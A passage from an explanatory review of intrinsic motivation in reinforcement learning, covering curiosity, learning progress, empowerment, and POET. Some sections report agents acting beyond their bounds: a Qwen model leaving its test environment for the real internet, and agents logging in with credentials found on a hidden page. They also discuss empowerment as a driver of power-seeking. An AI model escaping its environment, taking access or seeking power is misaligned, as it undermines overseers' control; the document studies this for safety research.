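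Learning progress avoids this problem, but measuring it takes a lot of computation, because the program has to update its predictor after an observation and then test it again. In 2017 and 2018, researchers working with video games mostly kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict every pixel, so it will stay curious about leaves that make no difference to it. Their curiosity module tries to filter out such things in four steps:

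1. A neural network compresses the current screen and the next screen into two short lists of features, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. A second network sees both lists and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess shapes the features. Blowing leaves don't help with it, so the first network has no incentive to represent them.
3. A third network sees only $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
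4. The agent's reward is the error of that prediction, $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room 3D maze where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. With the vest 350 steps away, the curious agent learned the task in 66% of runs (probably two out of three, since they ran each method three times). An agent without curiosity never learned it, and neither did one that predicted raw pixels. In an easier version of the task, they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and the agent with the module still got a perfect score.

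They also trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the level and learned to dodge or kill enemies. It could not pass a pit at 38%, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. When they moved the trained agent to the third level and kept training it on curiosity alone, it got worse. It had soon learned everything up to a hard obstacle, so its reward fell almost to zero, as it does with the pattern on the second television, and its policy decayed.

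The white noise was an easy test because the agent couldn't influence it. The module offers less protection if the agent can change the channel on a television, since what appears on the screen then depends on its actions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. Burda and colleagues also point out that features trained to reveal the agent's own actions may omit important things it cannot immediately affect.

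### Random network distillation

Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a curiosity reward that doesn't require predicting the future. The method uses two neural networks. The target network, whose connections are set at random and never trained, turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same screen, but trains only on screens that the agent has visited. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two lists.

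Suppose the target's output for a new room is (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.9). The reward is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. After many visits the predictor gives (0.29, −1.19), and the reward falls to 0.0002. The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves and matter only because the predictor gets them right for familiar screens and wrong for unfamiliar ones.

A perfect predictor would make no error even on screens the agent had never seen, so it would treat every screen as familiar. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so in practice the error did track rarity.

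The coin television is harmless here because it has only two screens, and both soon become familiar. With random static, each frame has one fixed correct answer, but almost every frame is new, so the static may still attract the agent until the predictor has learned how the target responds to static in general.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games in which points are rare. The best known is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to collect keys and avoid deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. All the agents in the table also received the game score as a reward.

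| Game | Distillation bonus | No bonus | Bonus for error about the next screen | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The previous best score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 3,700. Even without access to the score, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and in one run they found 21.

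The 400 points in the middle of the table come from an unintentional "noisy television". The experimenters had set the games to occasionally repeat the agent's previous action at random. An agent at the boundary between two rooms could not know whether one more step would take it across, so the agent that had to predict the next screen kept going back and forth between the rooms.

Distillation did not help with longer plans. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player must leave some easy doors shut to save two keys for the last room. The agent found this strategy only rarely, and by chance.

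In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, with random network distillation as one part of its exploration bonus. Go-Explore, published in 2021, went well beyond the earlier *Montezuma's Revenge* scores by keeping an archive of places it had reached, returning to them and exploring from there. Researchers have also kept refining random network distillation. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the target network instead of leaving it random.

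### Why curiosity raised game scores

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues is the better test of whether an agent can do without a task, because they rewarded agents for prediction error alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. They trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two physics simulations, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes.

An agent using Pathak and colleagues' type of features scored higher than one that pressed buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent playing 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. Beating random play is a weak test, though, and curious agents did worse than random play in a few games,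 such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well at games partly because designers arrange games so that a player who keeps looking for something new also makes progress. In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated, less predictable pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, because people had designed all 54 environments.

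Ending an episode when the agent dies can also reintroduce the designer's task. Suppose a curious agent receives a reward of about 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Staying alive forever is then worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. If death ends all future reward, dying is worth 0, so the agent learns to survive, which is most of the task in many games. Burda and colleagues note that in some games, including *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score.

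They therefore removed the end-of-game signal and treated death like any other change of scene. The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The restart rule was still in place, and the same agents would have a reason to die if it instead sent them to a room they had never seen.

The results also depended on which features the agents had to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because most of the prediction error came from small, irrelevant details. Features from a random, untrained network did surprisingly well, beating random play in 70% of the Atari games, which suggests that the games are visually simple. But when agents moved from a daytime level of *Super Mario Bros.* to a night-time one, those using Pathak and colleagues' features benefited from their earlier learning, while those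 using random features did not. Like the behaviour description in novelty search, the features determine which differences can earn a reward.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Roboticists kept working on learning progress and made it easier to measure by tracking it over groups of goals rather than single observations. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes autotelic agents of this kind. In one experiment, a simulated arm can pick up two sticks and use them to move toys, while a cat and a dog wander at random.

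The agent first chooses an object, then a random goal for it, such as a position for a toy. It looks up the past movement that came closest to this result and tries a slight variation. It also records what happened to every object, so a failed attempt to push a toy left can still teach it how to push the toy right.

In a fifth of its attempts, the agent leaves out the variation and measures its progress by comparing its distance from the goal with that of the most similar earlier attempt. If a toy ends up 30 cm from the goal and was 50 cm away after the earlier attempt, the progress is 20 cm. The agent usually picks an object with probability proportional to its recent average progress, but one choice in five is random. The cat ignores the arm, so progress on moving it averages about zero and the agent rarely picks it. OMNI, a later system, similarly uses learning progress to filter tasks.

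A course in the game *Minecraft* shows why the order of goals matters. The agent must use a pickaxe to break some blocks before it can reach a cart. Agents that acted at random never moved the cart in more than 800,000 attempts, and agents that practised only moving the cart failed too. But each earlier goal was a stepping stone, in Lehman and Stanley's sense, to the next. When the agent practised controlling its own position, it came across the pickaxe about 10% of the time. Practising with the pickaxe broke a block about 1% of the time, and practising on the blocks moved the cart about 8% of the time.

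Forestier and colleagues compared choosing objects by learning progress with choosing them at random and with following a curriculum they wrote by hand. The figures are medians.

| What the agent explored | Learning progress | Random choice | Hand-written order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the magnetic stick | 61% | 36% | 67% |
| Combinations of broken blocks | 84% | 77% | 100% |
| Different outcomes for the cart | 360 | 162 | 787 |
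| Positions of a joystick (real robot) | 18% | 11% | 17% |

Learning progress came close to the hand-written order in some cases but fell well short of it with the cart. Random choice also did fairly well, especially when the experimenters removed distractors like the cat. Much of the benefit of learning progress therefore seems to be that it keeps the agent from wasting time on things it can't control.

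The agent chose its own goals, but from a space that the designers had defined. They gave it a perceptual system that already divided the world into objects and tracked each one, and each goal was a target position or path for an object. Forestier and colleagues say that an agent could in principle learn these perceptual features itself. In one comparison, they put all the measurements into a single goal space that was not divided by object. The agent then covered only 11% of the stick's positions and, with the real robot, hardly moved anything. That agent also varied its movements in a cruder way, so the undivided goal space may not explain the whole difference.

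### Curiosity in language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the word "curiosity" to language models, sometimes loosely. *CDE* (2025) trains a model on ordinary tasks and adds a bonus when the model's answer is surprising, meaning that the model had given those words a low probability. The bonus can't exceed a set fraction of the task reward, because otherwise the model might learn to write strange, inaccurate answers.

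A position paper, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), objects to this usage. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. They argue that drawing many varied answers from a model with fixed weights changes what comes out, but not what the model can predict about the world. They would reserve "curious" for an agent that meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
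- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions by how much it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it has learned after the text it was working from is gone.

For open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. An agent studying a new material is only sampling if it generates twenty hypotheses and tests them in any order. To be curious, it would have to work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment. *CDE* fails the first condition because its bonus concerns the model's own words, not the environment.

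A language model does learn during a task, since everything it has read so far affects its next prediction. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, but say it fails the third, because the agent still acts to complete its task and not to learn, and the fourth, because the learning is lost once the text is gone. The third condition does separate curiosity from mere learning. The fourth is harder to defend, because a person who has forgotten everything by the next morning could still have been curious the day before.

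In the paper, Amayuelas and colleagues judge existing systems from their published designs and propose tests for systems whose workings nobody can inspect. They introduce no new mechanism and run no experiments. In one proposed test, when two actions are about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should vanish when researchers switch off the agent's intrinsic reward. They write that until someone runs such tests, the right conclusion is that curiosity has not been demonstrated. This is weaker than their headline claim that current language-model agents do not explore curiously.

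Some of their support comes from Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), who planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw documentation offering the full solution in 97.54% of attempts and asked for it in 0.53%. On command-line tasks, agents noticed the planted file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. With more time to reason, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution more often on those tasks, at a rate of 37% instead of 11%. But the measure doesn't distinguish a lack of curiosity from reluctance to cheat, and an agent that avoids an answer key may be behaving as its developers wanted.

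Amayuelas and colleagues count *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) as meeting the first four conditions. The system has three parts. One language model predicts what will happen in a text game about growing plants and feeding animals. Another writes hypotheses in plain English to improve those predictions. A small separate network acts in the game and earns a reward for finding events that the first model predicts badly when given the current hypotheses.

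Levy and colleagues compared three curiosity rewards by how much the resulting hypotheses improved predictions, on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 is perfect. For growing a plant, prediction error scored 0.62 and learning progress −0.07, while acting at random scored 0.34. Learning progress was too noisy to be useful when measured one event at a time, but its score rose to 0.42 when the researchers sorted events into six types by hand and averaged over each type. In this game, more complex events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. This gave prediction error an advantage that may not carry over to other worlds.

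Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a measure of information gain that takes less computation, using in-context learning instead of retraining. They hide one observation from a model's context and check how much worse the model predicts all later observations. But an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent any rules. For example, seeing a ball at the left edge of a table helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even for someone who knows exactly how balls roll. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions equals the true information gain in every environment. Their measure does approach the true gain over long runs when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

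The fifth condition, choosing what to investigate, comes closest to doing without a designer's task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how 175 people and five language models chose goals in a potion-brewing game. The experimenters wrote the list of six potions, but on each turn the player chose which one to make and guessed its recipe. The players did not know that a test on all the recipes would follow. People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them, and scored 0.64 in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they kept making potions they had already solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes, though its choices of potion still varied less than people's.

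Amayuelas and colleagues found no system that fully meets the fifth condition. They consider AutoDiscovery the closest. It has no set research question and searches human-supplied datasets for hypotheses whose tests change a language model's beliefs the most.

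## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for having options

Curiosity rewards an agent for meeting things it cannot yet predict. Empowerment, another kind of intrinsic reward, depends on how many different things the agent could bring about next, whether or not it does any of them. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) named this quantity and proposed it as a replacement for utility functions that designers write afresh for every system and task. The three researchers had noticed that people seek money, states seek power, and good players of the board game Othello seek positions with many available moves. They took these as examples of one principle, that you should keep your options open, other things being equal.

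### Measuring options in bits

The definition of empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Suppose someone presses one of four buttons and a distant lamp lights up. Two of the buttons turn it red, one green and one blue. Mutual information is the average amount that the received signal (the colour) reveals about the sent one (the button). If the person presses all four buttons equally often, the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If they press the two red buttons less often, so that each colour appears a third of the time, it rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. This is the highest value that any way of choosing buttons can give, and it is called the channel capacity.

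In empowerment, the sent signal is the agent's next $n$ actions and the received signal is what its sensors register afterwards:

$$E_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading when the sequence ends, $I$ is their mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

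Suppose an agent is in a large room divided into squares. At each step it can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it can sense its own position. In two steps ($n = 2$), an agent in the open can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6, which gives about 2.58 bits. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest empowerment will therefore leave the corner, although nobody gave it that goal, and the number of squares within its reach will rise from 6 to 8, 11, 12 and finally 13. Once it is two squares from every wall, no neighbouring square has higher empowerment, so it has no reason to go anywhere else.

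The agent doesn't have to try out the options it counts. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that an empowerment-driven agent doesn't follow the choice of actions that achieves the channel capacity. That choice is only used to score the state.

Empowerment also avoids the simplest noisy-television problem, because a screen that the agent's actions can't affect adds nothing to its empowerment.

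### The horizon and the sensors change the preferred state

Suppose the agent must choose between the centre of a closed room of three squares by three and the middle of a closed corridor one square wide and 21 squares long, and can't leave whichever it chooses. In $n = 2$ steps it can reach 9 squares in the room and 5 in the corridor, so it chooses the room. In $n = 10$ steps it can reach 9 squares in the room and all 21 in the corridor, so it chooses the corridor. Someone has to choose $n$, and no value is obviously right. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze of 100 squares at horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps and got a different map each time. With a long enough horizon, the agent could reach every square from every other, so all squares would have the same empowerment.

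The sensors matter just as much. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an endless grid and computed empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, empowerment is always $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits.

| The box | Can the agent sense the box? | Empowerment near the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes or no | Down to 5.86 bits |
| Pushable | Yes | Up to 7.79 bits |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so an agent has slightly more options away from it. A pushable box adds options, because the agent can end up in the same square with the box in different places. But if the agent can't sense the box, these outcomes look the same to it, and it has no reason to go near the box.

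Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to depend on what the agent can sense. In a companion paper, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, they note that a neurosurgeon may see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it doesn't count as control. They call the measure universal because the same formula applies to any body in any world, though its results vary with the sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A designer who fills in that matrix makes much the same choice as one who picks a behaviour description for novelty search.

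### Learning skills that lead to different places

Computing empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds. An agent with five actions can take 25 different two-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) note that the usual algorithm has exponential complexity, and they replace it with an approximation that neural networks can learn.

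Their version still scored fixed sequences of actions, which an agent carries out without observing its surroundings along the way. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, showed that this can badly underestimate an agent's options. They built a grid coloured like a chessboard, where only left and right were safe on one colour, only up and down were safe on the other, and a wrong move sent the agent to a trap. Moves also failed at random, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which colour it was on. By the original measure, the open part of this grid offers almost no options and the agent should stay in a safe corridor, but an agent that checks the colour before each step can cross the open part safely.

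Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced action sequences with policies that react to what the agent sees. They called these options, and later papers usually call them skills. Training works as follows:

1. The agent picks a skill $z$ at random, for instance one of 30, and follows it until it ends in some state $s_f$.
2. A second network looks at $s_f$ and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s_f)$ that the agent was using skill $z$.
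3. The agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s_f) - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that skill in the first place.
4. The second network trains on the right answer, and the agent trains on the reward.

If the network gives the right skill a probability of 0.5, the reward is $\log_2(0.5 \times 30)$, or about 3.9 bits. If it can only guess, it gives each skill a probability of 1/30, and the reward is zero. The agent can earn a high reward only if its skills end in different places. In a grid where the agent was pushed at random after one step in five, it learned 30 skills that each went to a different area.

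Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended the idea to simulated robots. Their method, known as DIAYN, maximises

$$I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S),$$

where $S$ is the state, $A$ the action, $Z$ the skill and $H$ entropy, a measure of randomness. The first term rewards skills that are recognisable from the states they visit. The second favours varied actions, which pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if it is far from the others. The last term discourages skills that differ only in their actions, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. DIAYN also checks every state along the way instead of only the last, and it picks all skills equally often. When Gregor and colleagues' method learned how often to pick each skill, it soon kept using the few that were already distinctive, and the rest never improved.

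With no reward for any task, a simulated "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but not to walk in a straight line. Some of the skills solved benchmark tasks that the agent had never been given.

The experimenters found those skills by checking them against the benchmark's reward. To train an agent for a task, Eysenbach and colleagues pick the skill that already scores highest on it and continue training from there, which was faster than starting from scratch if the earlier training isn't counted. The method therefore still uses a human-designed task to evaluate the skills. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) reports a navigation problem in which none of the DIAYN skills reached the goal, because too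 many of the states that made skills recognisable were useless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that skills also tend not to share states. This is a problem for household tasks such as cooking and washing up, which both happen in the kitchen.

### What such skills can cover

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that maximising the mutual information between skills and states does not teach an agent the best policy for every possible task. An agent that learned all of these policies would not need to know its task in advance.

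A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. In a world with three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and the points that policies can produce form a polygon inside it. If the reward depends only on the state, some best policy always lies at a corner of the polygon, and every corner is best for some reward. Maximising mutual information places skills only at these corners, so each learned skill is the best policy for some reward.

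But it doesn't reach all the corners. The skills it uses must all be equally far from their average, and in general at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ points can meet that condition, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions there can be up to $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ corners. In a world with ten states and four actions, the agent would learn at most ten distinct skills, and any more would be duplicates, while there could be more than a million best policies.

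The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Maximising mutual information brings this average as close as possible to the policy furthest from it, so the average is the best starting point when the agent will later face whichever reward is worst for that starting point. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state, which real algorithms can't do. It also covers only the worst case, and there is no reason to expect people to choose the tasks for which an agent is least prepared. The theorem therefore supports skill discovery more as preparation for tasks that people set later than as a way of doing without such tasks.

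### Having options without using them

An agent that maximises empowerment stays in the middle of the room, because it has the most options there. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of reward. A person who always maximised their options would save their money unless spending it opened up more options than it closed. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment only as a rule of thumb for when one doesn't know what to do.

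Empowerment may be more useful for measuring agents than for motivating them. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated how much control language model agents have over websites and software tools. They used "effective" empowerment, which drops the maximum from the formula and takes the mutual information under the agent's actual policy. This measures the influence the agent exerts rather than the influence it could have. Their method converts text into lists of numbers and trains networks to identify which later observation follows from the current one, with and without information about the agent's action. The difference between the two results estimates how much the action mattered.

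On three of the four kinds of website in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, agents with higher empowerment also scored better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks were hard for the reasoning about prices they required rather than for the navigation. The comparison covered only four models, including GPT-4o and o3, and the correlation across all the sites together was 0.39.

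High empowerment estimates sometimes came from useless activity. One Qwen model left the test environment for the real internet in 40% of its Reddit runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smaller models got higher estimates because they made up invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues also note that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones, although the poor ones count as more options.

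The estimate itself uses no goals or rewards, and on WebArena it adds about 5% to the cost of running the agents. But Song and colleagues still gave the agents goals, many of them written by a language model, to get them to do enough for the estimate to work.

### Power over other people

In the same paper, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, while typing invalid ones scored slightly below zero, which is an artefact of the approximation. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps in estimated empowerment to detect when an agent gains access it should not have. An agent rewarded for empowerment would look for these same jumps, which helps to explain why empowerment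 worries safety researchers.

Many researchers already expect capable agents to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) outlines the argument that power helps with many goals, so agents with very different goals may all pursue it. The argument is contested, partly because it often assumes that AI agents are well described as having goals and optimising them. Rewarding empowerment makes that debate less relevant, because the designer has made having options the goal.

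An agent can gain options without reducing anyone else's, but the formula doesn't require this. Suppose an agent with a two-step horizon stands in the middle of a five-square corridor, with a person on the next square. The agent can reach three squares, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Without the person, it could reach all five, and its empowerment would be 2.32 bits. If the agent can sense and push people, they also add to its empowerment, as the pushable box does. How dangerous this is depends on the agent's horizon and sensors. Money and allies might increase the empowerment of an agent that looks a year ahead in the real world, but they would do little for one that looks two steps ahead in a grid.

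### Maximising a person's options instead

Designers can reward an AI assistant for increasing the empowerment of the person it serves, rather than its own. The assistant then doesn't need to know the person's goal, because it helps by making many goals easier to reach. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to code completion in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent.

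The Empower method assumes that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. For each training example, the method cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The running product is then 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.36. The fourth piece brings it below the threshold, so the assistant learns to write the first three and stop.

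In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long as the other model's, which may explain some of the preference.

It is less clear whether the method maximises empowerment. Ellis and colleagues use the unpredictability of what a person types next as an upper bound on its influence, but the influence can be much lower. For example, a programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. In addition, a language model standing in for the human wrote the programs in the training data.

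Helping one person can reduce other people's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

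| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another grid, the bystander began trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. The empowerment objective did better than goal inference throughout, though the difference was significant only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the objective gave the assistant little reason to freeze the bystander because they assumed the bystander would move at random when calculating the user's future options.

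They also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 grids where serving the user alone had harmed the bystander, the bystander gained in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

Even with only one person present, that person may not want more options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a formula for a human's empowerment around a robot, and the formula does not include the person's goal. If someone is reading in a corner, an assistant that maximised their options over two steps would move their chair to the middle of the room.

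Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to deal with several of these problems at once. Their measure allows for a wide variety of possible human goals and for people's limited rationality, and it penalises inequality and risk. They cautiously judge that an AI system that maximised this measure "softly", without pushing it to the extreme, might be safer than one that pursued an ordinary utility function. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also combines the power of many people over time.

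Such measures require someone to decide how to weigh one person's options against another's. Suppose an assistant can leave the user with 5 bits of empowerment and the bystander with 1, or leave each with 3. The total is 6 either way, so any penalty for inequality favours the equal split. If the equal split left them with only 2 bits each, the choice would depend on the size of the penalty, which a person has to set.

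## POET: generating environments together with the agents that solve them

Novelty search, curiosity and empowerment all work in a world that a designer has already built, where an agent can run out of new things to do. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, makes new environments while its agents are still learning. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tried it on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker.

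### Mazes and maze solvers

POET builds on minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published in 2017. A minimal criterion is a threshold that candidates must meet to stay in the population, and those that meet it are not ranked. Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside neural networks that navigated them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes grew more complex and the networks continued to solve them, although the method used no behaviour description or archive.

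Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the maze method. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better. And if a new maze is slightly too hard for every current network, the method deletes it, even if one of those networks could have learned to solve it with a little practice. POET lets agents practise, and its pass mark is meant to keep courses that an agent could learn to solve.

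### How POET works

The walker has motors at its hips and knees and ten sensors that measure the distance to obstacles. At each step its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if it falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moved forward, $\Delta\text{angle}$ is the change in the tilt of its body, and torque is the effort of its motors. A run ends when the walker falls, reaches the end of the course or uses up 2,000 steps. It has solved the course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

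Five features describe a course:

| Feature | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The first three are ranges, so one course can contain both narrow and wide gaps. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats these operations:

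1. It finds the courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200 and makes up to 512 mutated copies of them. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
2. It keeps a new course only if that agent scores between 50 and 300 on it.
3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using novelty search's formula with $k = 5$ and a course's features in place of a robot's behaviour.
4. Starting with the most novel course, it tries agents from the other courses, pairs the new course with the best one and checks the pass mark again. When there are more than 20 active courses, it moves the oldest to an archive.
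5. It trains every agent on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tests 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.
6. At regular intervals it tries every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Suppose an agent scores 240 on a course with small gaps, and POET makes three mutated copies of that course. POET keeps a copy with wider gaps, where the agent scores 150. It discards one with tall stumps as too hard, because the agent scores −60, and one with smoother ground as too easy, because the agent scores 310. One passage of the paper gives priority to the courses with the lowest scores, but the pseudocode gives priority to the most novel ones.

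### Leaving a course and coming back

In one run, the walker on a flat course learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET added small stumps to a copy of the course and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy often tripped, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tested the copy on the original flat course, where it beat the crouching walker and replaced it.

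With no stumps to clear, the new walker developed a faster gait that used less energy, and its score reached 349 within 3,000 iterations. When the experimenters turned transfers off and trained the crouching walker on flat ground for the same time, it reached only 309 and never stood up. Both scores are far above the pass mark, so minimal criterion coevolution would not have selected for the better gait. Training on stumps was a stepping stone to walking well on flat ground, and a designer might not have thought to try it.

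In each run, POET checked roughly 19,000 times whether an agent from another course did better than the current one, and about half of these checks led to a replacement. That rate overstates how useful transfers were, because scores vary by chance and an agent needed only one good score to replace another. But when Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without transfers, it solved no courses in the hardest class.

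### Can other methods solve the same courses?

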